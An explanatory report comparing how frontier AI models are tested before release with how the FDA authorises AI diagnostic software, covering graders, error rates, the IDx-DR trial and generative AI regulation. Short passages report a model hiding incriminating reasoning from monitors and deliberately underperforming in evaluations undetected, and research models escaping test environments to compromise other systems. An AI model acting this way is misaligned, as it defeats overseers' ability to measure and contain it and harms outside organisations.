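# Evidence standards for releasing AI models on the strength of automated tests

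## How AI models are tested before release, and what outsiders cannot see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer that trains it also decides whether to release it and with what safeguards. Developers base that decision largely on automated evaluations, in which software sets the tasks, runs the model and scores the results with little or no human judgement. Some evaluations measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others measure how it responds to people who ask for such help, or how it behaves when it works unsupervised. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that evaluation results inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it, and warns that a safety claim is no sounder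 than the test behind it.

Developers also test by hand. Automated tests run quickly but often give only partial insight, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The report says that expert red teaming and uplift studies take longer but probe deeper. In expert red teaming, specialists deliberately attack or misuse the model. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help.

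Outsiders judging a release have to judge the tests, usually without seeing them in full. Medical device regulators have a similar task when they approve diagnostic software whose workings they cannot inspect.

### The parts of an automated evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into poorly protected web servers without human help. Its engineers create 200 test problems, called the task set. Each problem is a small practice server with one planted security flaw and a secret code word stored where only an intruder could read it.

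Another piece of software, the harness, runs the model on the tasks. For each task, it starts a fresh copy of the server, cut off from the internet, and prompts the model to find the code word on the server and report it. It gives the model tools, in this case a command line and a password-guessing program. It carries out the model's commands, reports the results back to the model, and stops after 100 commands. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, divides this software into two parts. The evaluation harness hands out tasks, keeps the record and adds up the results. The agent harness lets the model use tools and act over many steps, so a test of an "agent" always tests the model and its agent harness together.

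The harness can change the result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of models on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text in which models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score at the smaller budget was accurate for that budget but badly misleading as an estimate of what the model could do. Testers' efforts to get a model to show its full ability are called elicitation.

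When the model has finished, the grader scores its answer. In the invented test, the grader is a few lines of code that compare the reported word with the right one. Such code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it works only when success can be checked exactly. For open-ended answers, developers often use a second AI model as the grader, give it written marking instructions, and calibrate it against human experts, who are slower and cost more. The grader also has to check the right evidence. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight, when success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

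Suppose the model finds the code word on 62 of the 200 servers, or 31%. Before the test, the developer set a threshold of 35%, at which the model would need stronger safeguards, so the model passes. The release claim is the specific, testable statement on which the decision rests. Here it might be that the model, working alone, breaks into fewer than 35% of servers of this kind.

That 31% comes from a single attempt per server, and a model's output varies from run to run. Engineers commonly summarize repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. A model that gets into a given server 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries. A protection that holds 99% of the time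 has only about a 37% chance of holding through a hundred attempts. Real intruders can usually try again, so a single-attempt percentage can understate the danger.

### Capability, safeguard and behaviour tests

The break-in test is a capability test, which measures whether a model can do something dangerous. Developers often run such tests on a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards.

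Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections hold. These protections include refusals the developer trains into the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Testers send forbidden requests, some using jailbreaks (wording designed to get around the protections), and count how many get through. The relevant version to test is the one the public will use, with all protections switched on.

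A behaviour test checks whether a model acts as intended on ordinary work, with no attacker needed. For example, it may check whether the model stays within what the user authorised or admits that it failed to finish. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A ratio like this shows improvement on an older model but not how often the new one misbehaves, and a decision to release it depends on that rate.

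Safety test results under one set of safeguards or settings cannot stand in for results under another. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so they share their underlying capabilities, but a safeguard result for one provides little evidence about the other. In its system card for the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, where the model does the least intermediate work before it answers, because most use happens there. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a typical user will encounter, but the results are a poor guide to how the model behaves at higher settings.

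In all three kinds of test, careless work tends to make a model look safer than it is. A weak harness can hide dangerous capabilities, feeble attacks make thin safeguards look strong, and artificial situations may never provoke the bad behaviour or may give the model clues that it is under test. Some mistakes have the opposite effect, as when a broken safeguard grader flags harmless answers. A developer in a hurry to release has no commercial reason to test more carefully, and a reader who sees only a reassuring score cannot tell whether the model is safe or the testing was poor.

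### How often the grader is right

Medicine has established terms for test errors, and they apply well to AI graders. In a hypothetical safeguard test, a developer sends 1,000 requests to the model, and an AI grader flags the answers it classes as harmful. A panel of experts then reads all 1,000 answers without seeing the grader's marks. The panel's verdict is the reference standard, which means the best available independent determination of the truth, and the developer can judge the grader against it.

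| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flagged | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Grader cleared | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 931 of 950, or 98%. Reports need to give both figures together, because a grader that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity.

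In this table, the grader's harmful rate of 5.9% is close to the true rate of 5% only because its ten misses and nineteen false alarms partly cancel. If the developer improves the model until only 5 answers in 1,000 are harmful, the same grader will catch about 4 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 995. The reported rate will then be 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and five in six flags will be false. A grader with 98% specificity may therefore be good enough for testing one model but useless for a safer one.

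The sensitivity of 80% is an estimate based on only 50 harmful answers. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For 40 out of 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. For 400 out of 500, it would narrow to between 76% and 83%. In the break-in test, a score of 62 out of 200, or 31%, has an interval from about 25% to 38%. That interval includes the 35% threshold, so the model passed, but its true rate may be above the threshold.

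The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not for unrealistic servers, too small a budget or experts who were wrong. A reference standard is also much easier to find for a grader than for a whole evaluation. To measure how sensitive the break-in test is as a detector of dangerous models, the developer would need many models already known to be dangerous or safe in the real world, and no such collection exists. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the nearest substitute is a threat simulation, in which novices carry out a mock version of the harmful project with and without the model, and the testers compare how far they get.

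### What nobody can read, and what outsiders are not shown

Anyone can observe a frontier model's outputs, and its developer can also inspect every one of the enormous set of numbers inside it that training has adjusted. But nobody can reliably tell from those numbers why the model produced a given output. Researchers have partial methods for doing this, and Anthropic's system card includes analyses of the model's internals alongside tests of its outward behaviour.

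Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of problems. This evidence is useful but may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from adversarial tests and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often overall.

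People wrote the test's tasks, prompts and grader instructions, and the developer can read and share them. If outsiders cannot see them, the developer has chosen not to show them. The developer cannot similarly disclose an explanation of the model's internals, because it does not have one.

Developers have reasons for keeping tests private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Public tasks may also end up in training data, after which a model can score well from memory, so OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. These are decent arguments against publishing every task, but they are weaker against showing the tasks in confidence to a vetted reviewer. They hardly apply to facts such as the number of tasks or the grader's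 error rate, which would not help anyone make a weapon.

The security researcher Thorsten Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. He cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got beyond their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered the events, reproduced them or checked the accounts. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the competitive pressures that shape the models also shape the tests. Outsiders could look for that influence if they could see the tasks and the grader.

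### Who tests, who reports and who decides

Several large developers have published safety frameworks that set out when they will test a model for dangerous capabilities and how they will respond to the results. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company names in advance certain capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a biological weapon. Some frameworks require a fixed list of protections for a model with such a capability, while others require the developer to make a second assessment with the protections in place before deciding on release.

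The frameworks describe these limits in words, but tests produce numbers, so the developer's own staff decide whether a score reaches a limit. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In another test, the helpful-only version ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and because its targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, but Anthropic must have known before it ran the test that the targets were simulated, and it is hard to see what score it would have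 counted as conclusive.

The developer summarises the tests and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics including weapons risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests and the model's conduct. Anthropic states in the card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

The developer also decides whether to release the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown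 flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released it with stronger protections. In both cases, the company that made the decision had also set the limit and run most or much of the testing.

Safety testing depends on companies voluntarily working with third parties, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The developer may also have a say in what evaluators publish. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a review of its risk report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, although *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic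 redacted nothing.

Outside testing before a release can move quickly. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group first got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated release candidates on 6 November. SecureBio had a week to test them and finish its report, and OpenAI released the model four days after receiving the report.

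## How medical device regulators admit diagnostic software they cannot see inside

The maker of a diagnostic program, like the developer of a frontier model, usually runs or pays for the tests of its own product. But in the United States, the maker generally cannot sell the program until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and agreed. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Many of them contain neural networks, whose individual answers nobody can fully explain.

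US law requires "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", which a maker can provide without explaining each output. The maker states a narrow claim, then shows that it holds when the intended users operate the device. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an eye-screening program. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the images.

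### Intended use, risk class and route to market

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. IDx-DR lets an ordinary clinic screen for it. A staff member photographs both retinas, and the software reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it has not, or that the images are too poor to use. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. The software recommends another screening in a year for those with a negative result.

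A manufacturer has to state the device's intended use, meaning its general purpose, and its indications for use, meaning the condition, patients and setting. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, shows how narrow these statements can be. Health care providers may use IDx-DR on adults who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, with one model of camera. The label warns that it does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease. From such a claim, the manufacturer knows which patients to recruit for a trial and what counts as an error.

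What a manufacturer claims its software does also determines whether the FDA has authority over it. According to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), software that only transcribes a doctor's notes probably falls outside the agency's remit, but it could become a medical device if it suggested diagnoses. Some companies avoid review by making no explicit medical claims or by presenting a product as a wellness tool, and consumers may not realise that the FDA has never examined it.

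The FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I covers low-risk items such as tongue depressors. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including many that use AI, and Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm. The route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar device, called a predicate, is already on sale.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
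|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A predicate exists | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate, often without a clinical trial |
| De Novo classification | No predicate exists, and the risk is low to moderate | The device is safe and effective under a set of "special controls", which also bind later devices of the same type |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | Strong clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, which the FDA reviews in depth |

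IDx-DR had no predicate, so its maker, IDx, filed a De Novo request on 12 January 2018. The FDA granted it on 11 April and placed the device in Class II. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the decision created a new device type for which IDx-DR could serve as the predicate. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared a product of the same type from AEYE Health in November 2022. Later devices that follow this route must still provide clinical performance data under the special controls for retinal software.

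For the FDA's review of IDx-DR, the company submitted a hazard analysis, the software's architecture, a list of unresolved faults and a description of its algorithms. The program has separate detectors for the marks that eye doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a result. Reviewers could therefore check that the design made medical sense, even though most of the detectors are neural networks whose individual outputs they could not explain. A frontier model is not built from parts with known functions, so its examiners have even less information to work with.

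### Testing the software alone, and testing its users

In a standalone performance study, testers run the software on cases with a reference standard and count its errors. This is the medical equivalent of most automated evaluations. Such a study suits a device that gives a result by itself, but is less informative about one that advises a doctor, who may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

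A reader study measures how doctors perform with the software. Several doctors read the same set of cases with and without it, often some weeks apart so they do not remember the images. Suppose a program for chest scans finds 90 of 100 cancers by itself. Radiologists find 80 without it and only 84 with it, because they dismiss some of its correct marks. If the maker claims the program helps radiologists find cancer, the relevant result is the increase from 80 to 84. The study also has to count false alarms, since doctors who trust the program too much may send more healthy patients for biopsies.

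AI developers' uplift studies follow the same logic. A developer that claims a model gives novices little help with a weapon needs this kind of evidence, because the model's solo score on a biology exam does not measure how much the model helps them.

No doctor reads the images for IDx-DR, so a standalone study was the right choice. The person who takes the photographs still affects the result.

### The IDx-DR trial

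*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the FDA's decision. The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after one four-hour training session. Expert photographers would have given the software better images than it would get in normal use.

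For the reference standard, expert photographers photographed each patient again with a different camera, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and made a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded eye images for clinical trials, graded the photographs on an established severity scale, and the majority grade was used. Neither the photographers nor the readers saw the software's results.

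IDx paid for the trial, which gave it an interest in the outcome, but it had little opportunity to interfere. One outside firm managed the data and audited the sites. A second firm locked the software before the trial began, maintained it, and kept the images and results from IDx until the data were final. The FDA had commented on the endpoints and statistics beforehand, and nobody analysed the results partway through.

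Of the 900 patients, 892 completed the procedures, and 819 had both a grade from the reading centre and a usable result from the software.

| | Reading centre: more than mild disease | Reading centre: no or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model specified in the trial protocol. The model corrects the specificity for a change in recruitment midway through the trial, when the sites sought out patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. The software missed mostly milder cases and flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight. About 73% of the patients it flagged had the disease, as did about 4% of those it cleared.

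The IDx-DR trial had targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and both results exceeded them. The formal test, however, was whether the data could rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, which is entirely above 75% but includes values below 85%. If the FDA had required confidence that the true sensitivity was above 85%, IDx-DR would have failed. Specificity, with an interval of 88.3% to 92.7%, would have met either standard. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its confidence interval must exceed it.

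The device, which works without a doctor, had a sensitivity of 87%. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists examining patients directly achieved average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. The comparison is rough because the patients and conditions differed. The relevant baseline for a device is current practice, which for many people with diabetes means no eye examination at all.

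The headline results leave out 73 patients who completed the procedures. Forty had no full grade from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all forty, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the target but still high enough to pass the formal test. The software rejected the images of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would reduce the raw sensitivity from 87% to 83%. Under the label's instructions, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so whether the disease goes undetected depends on what the clinic does next. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* also found lower accuracy in routine use once it counted patients without a usable image.

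An almost identical version of the software had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The trial's investigators attribute the ten-point drop to worse photographs, a more demanding reference standard and a less selective set of patients. A developer that tested only in the laboratory would have expected the device to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the trial.

### The rules that stand in for inspection

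Reviewers cannot check the reasoning behind each result, so they rely on rules about how the maker tests the device. One rule requires test data to be separate from training data. The IDx-DR trial locked the software before enrolling its first patient, so no trial image could have been in the training data. Makers that test on stored images have to use their records to show that the two sets are separate. The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators have jointly published ten principles of good machine learning practice. One calls for independent training and test data and asks developers to consider less obvious overlaps, such as images from the same patient or hospital in both sets.

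Another rule is to test at several sites, because software can learn the quirks of one hospital's cameras or patients. Testing IDx-DR at ten clinics gave some protection against this. Its maker also ran a smaller study of 24 people and 240 sets of images, in which results agreed 99.6% of the time across operators and cameras.

Makers also report results by subgroup, since a good average can hide poor performance for some patients. The IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity or site on sensitivity. This finding offers limited reassurance because the software missed only 25 cases, too few to reveal anything but large differences, and only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian.

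Users get the evidence from the label. For retinal software, the special controls require the label to summarise performance for each output with confidence intervals, describe the patients and clinics in the trial, and list the factors that reduce image quality. Doctors can use this information to judge whether the trial patients resemble their own.

The FDA issued broader draft guidance on testing and labelling AI devices in January 2025. In it, the agency asks makers to explain how they kept test data independent, and to state in plain language how the device uses AI, how well it performs and where bias may arise. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. Until the guidance is final, it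 indicates what reviewers are likely to ask for but is not settled FDA policy.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion may qualify for this exemption. In 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that software built on complex, non-transparent algorithms might not. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, objected that the agency's reading of the law could discourage developers from putting useful, low-risk AI into health records.

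An opaque program can reach the market, but it may lose its exemption from review. IDx-DR gave clinicians no chance to check its reasoning, and the company had to run a trial instead. The arrangement is sensible as long as users can check the software's advice in practice, but a tired doctor with a minute per patient may never review the basis for a recommendation, even with the right to do so.

### Officials disagree about unexplained models

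FDA officials disagree about how much explanation to demand of AI models. Hilary Marston, the agency's chief medical officer, said a "black box" model could be a problem because reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI’s Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?*. Officials from the centres that regulate drugs and biological products had said that unexplainable models could be acceptable, although transparency was important. Neither centre regulates devices, so their view may not apply to diagnostic software.

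Marston's objection is about repeating an analysis, which does not always require understanding the model. Reviewers can rerun a locked program on the same images and compare the results with the maker's, even if they don't know how it works. They cannot do this if they have only a table of scores, or if the model has changed since the test. A regulator could accept an unexplained model and still insist on a fixed version that its own staff can run.

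### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

IDx-DR takes a fixed number of photographs and has three possible outputs. A generative AI device, such as a chatbot that advises patients, can receive almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time, so no trial could cover every conversation. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might evaluate such devices. The paper states that it is not guidance, proposes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

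Whether the FDA has authorised such a device depends on the definition. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that it had not yet authorised any. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The model reportedly handles the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the care, which may explain why the department did not count it.

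The paper proposes judging the risk of each device function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information, such as a heart disease risk score, without recommending anything. Others, in order of increasing independence, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act fully on their own.

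Both axes matter. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high-risk, although a chatbot might give both in the same tone. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Telling the patient to talk to a doctor does not make advice less directive. The paper also recognises that a conversation may drift from general information to instructions.

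For evidence, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach that borrows from the way doctors qualify. Medical schools cannot test students on every patient they will ever meet, so they use exams, supervised practice and later reassessment. The equivalent of the exam is benchmarking, a set of automated or otherwise repeatable tests without patients. The paper lists ten elements that these tests could cover:

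- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, and admitting uncertainty
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication
- **Generalizability:** giving consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions, and serving different groups of patients equally well
- **Agentic conduct:** planning and carrying out multi-step tasks safely, for devices that do so

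Refusing too many proper questions would count as a failure too, as would sending everyone to the emergency department.

The tests would cover the finished device, with its prompts, filters and user interface, because a language model's score alone is weak evidence about a product built on it. Makers would fix the methods and pass marks in advance. The people who judge the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer and, by Innolitics' account, so would an AI model acting as the judge. This is stricter than the usual practice in frontier AI, where developers often choose and configure their own graders. The FDA also asks whether outside organisations could hold hidden test sets, since public ones may have leaked into training data.

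After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the paper describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour.

| Approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from real past patients |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs do not affect care |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients who consult the device |
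| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers enrol patients and measure results as the device is used, sometimes in a randomised trial |

Open-ended advice often has no single correct answer to compare it with. The FDA suggests that a panel of clinicians could set the standard, or that the device might have to match a typical doctor. It also asks whether studies of some devices should measure the human and the AI as a team, as in a reader study. The law firm WSGR notes another question in the paper, about comparing a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

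The paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would need. Judging by the order of the two lists, a simple risk score might need only a retrospective evaluation, while an autonomous stroke device might need a prospective study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies the missing evidence requirements as a major gap and adds that the FDA's paper does not explain how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

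The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Changes to the underlying model are a particular worry because another company may make them without involving the device maker. The model's developer could give the FDA a confidential file describing the model's training data, its known failures and plans for notifying customers of updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. Participation would be voluntary, and the paper concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

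### Objections from industry and lawyers

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes in principle. But it argues that neither companies nor reviewers could place a device on them consistently, because the boundary between giving information and directing action is unclear. It also fears that the grid could become a new classification system without a change in the law. If a small difference in description brought much heavier requirements, companies would design their products around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.

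The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" and would prefer tests of particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, with a record of where the device is reliable and where it is not. The FDA's ten elements already include several such tasks, so the two positions are closer than their wording suggests. Still, the Chamber has a point that people may read too much into the result. A doctor's licence implies that the doctor can deal sensibly with unfamiliar cases, and a device that passes ten kinds of test does not necessarily deserve the same trust.

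Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that much of the paper is familiar, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the checks that device makers already carry out. Her more serious criticism is that the FDA does not explain how a maker should set its pass marks. IDx had pass marks for sensitivity and specificity before its trial began. For a chatbot that answers thousands of different questions, somebody has to decide what counts as an unacceptable answer and how many are too many. Without that decision, the FDA cannot tell from even an excellent set of benchmarks whether to authorise the device.

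Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do the work of doctors, whom the states license. These lawyers also expect confusion among regulators.

The proposal to rely more on monitoring and less on studies before launch has divided opinion. Innolitics, which is paid to help companies through FDA review, is enthusiastic. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product at one moment and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomes the attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose, but she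 did not propose cutting the evidence before launch. Monitoring cannot fully replace that evidence, because patients have already been exposed to a dangerous error by the time monitoring reveals it, and some errors, such as a missed stroke, cannot be put right.

The FDA probably won't have firm rules on generative AI soon. Draft guidance is among its priorities for fiscal year 2027, but a draft still has to go through comment and revision. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

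### Notified bodies in Europe, and the UK regulator

In the European Union, the manufacturer of most diagnostic software applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices. No central EU agency authorises devices as the FDA does in the United States. Many notified bodies are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses which one will make the decision and pays its fees. The body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical documents, including the clinical evidence. If it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. Outsiders usually learn less about why a device was certified than they would from an FDA decision summary like the one for IDx-DR. In the United States, makers of some lower-risk devices can choose an accredited outside organisation to review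 a 510(k) submission, but the FDA makes the final decision.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices, while organisations called approved bodies assess the riskier ones. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the CE mark. The MHRA faces the same difficulty with generative AI as the FDA. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that officials from the two agencies discussed possible new frameworks at an industry conference in Boston in October 2026.

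## How well medical approval has worked, and whether it suits AI models

Most AI medical devices on the US market were released with much less published evidence than IDx-DR had. Several teams have measured the gap, and their results depend on what they count as evidence.

### How many authorised devices have published clinical evidence

Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and Duke University looked for clinical validation of the 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022, counting any test of safety and effectiveness on real patient data. As MedTech Dive reported in 2024, they found no such test for 226 devices, or 43%. Another 144 had retrospective evidence, usually from data that already existed when the study began. A further 148 had prospective evidence, which for 22 of them included a randomised controlled trial.

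"Prospective" is a broad term here. Chouffani El Fassi said it would include a doctor trying an AI-assisted ultrasound probe on a patient and rating its usefulness from 1 to 5. Such a study can reveal a bad user interface, but not how often a device misses disease.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, used a stricter standard. Among all the AI devices authorised by December 2025, they found 34 with registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. The figure of 34 is probably too low, because the team found trials through registry links in the FDA's public summaries and would have missed any not listed there. Requiring an outcome that patients would notice is also a harsh test for diagnostic software.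 The IDx-DR trial would fail it because it measured accuracy, which is reasonable when doctors already know how to treat the disease.

Many of these makers broke no rule. Most used the FDA's 510(k) route, which often requires no clinical data. In G2 Intelligence's *Has Your AI Been Validated?* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi said his team had not been very critical of the FDA, partly because nobody knew what would happen if more devices had to be clinically validated.

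### Missing evidence and recalls

If weak evidence allows faulty devices onto the market, devices without clinical validation should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 (6.3%) of the devices, in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of those events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

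Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. But devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push publicly traded companies to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more users find the faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

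A later analysis makes the link look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorted 903 devices by what their public documents reported.

| Public documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Report a clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| State that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Give no information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

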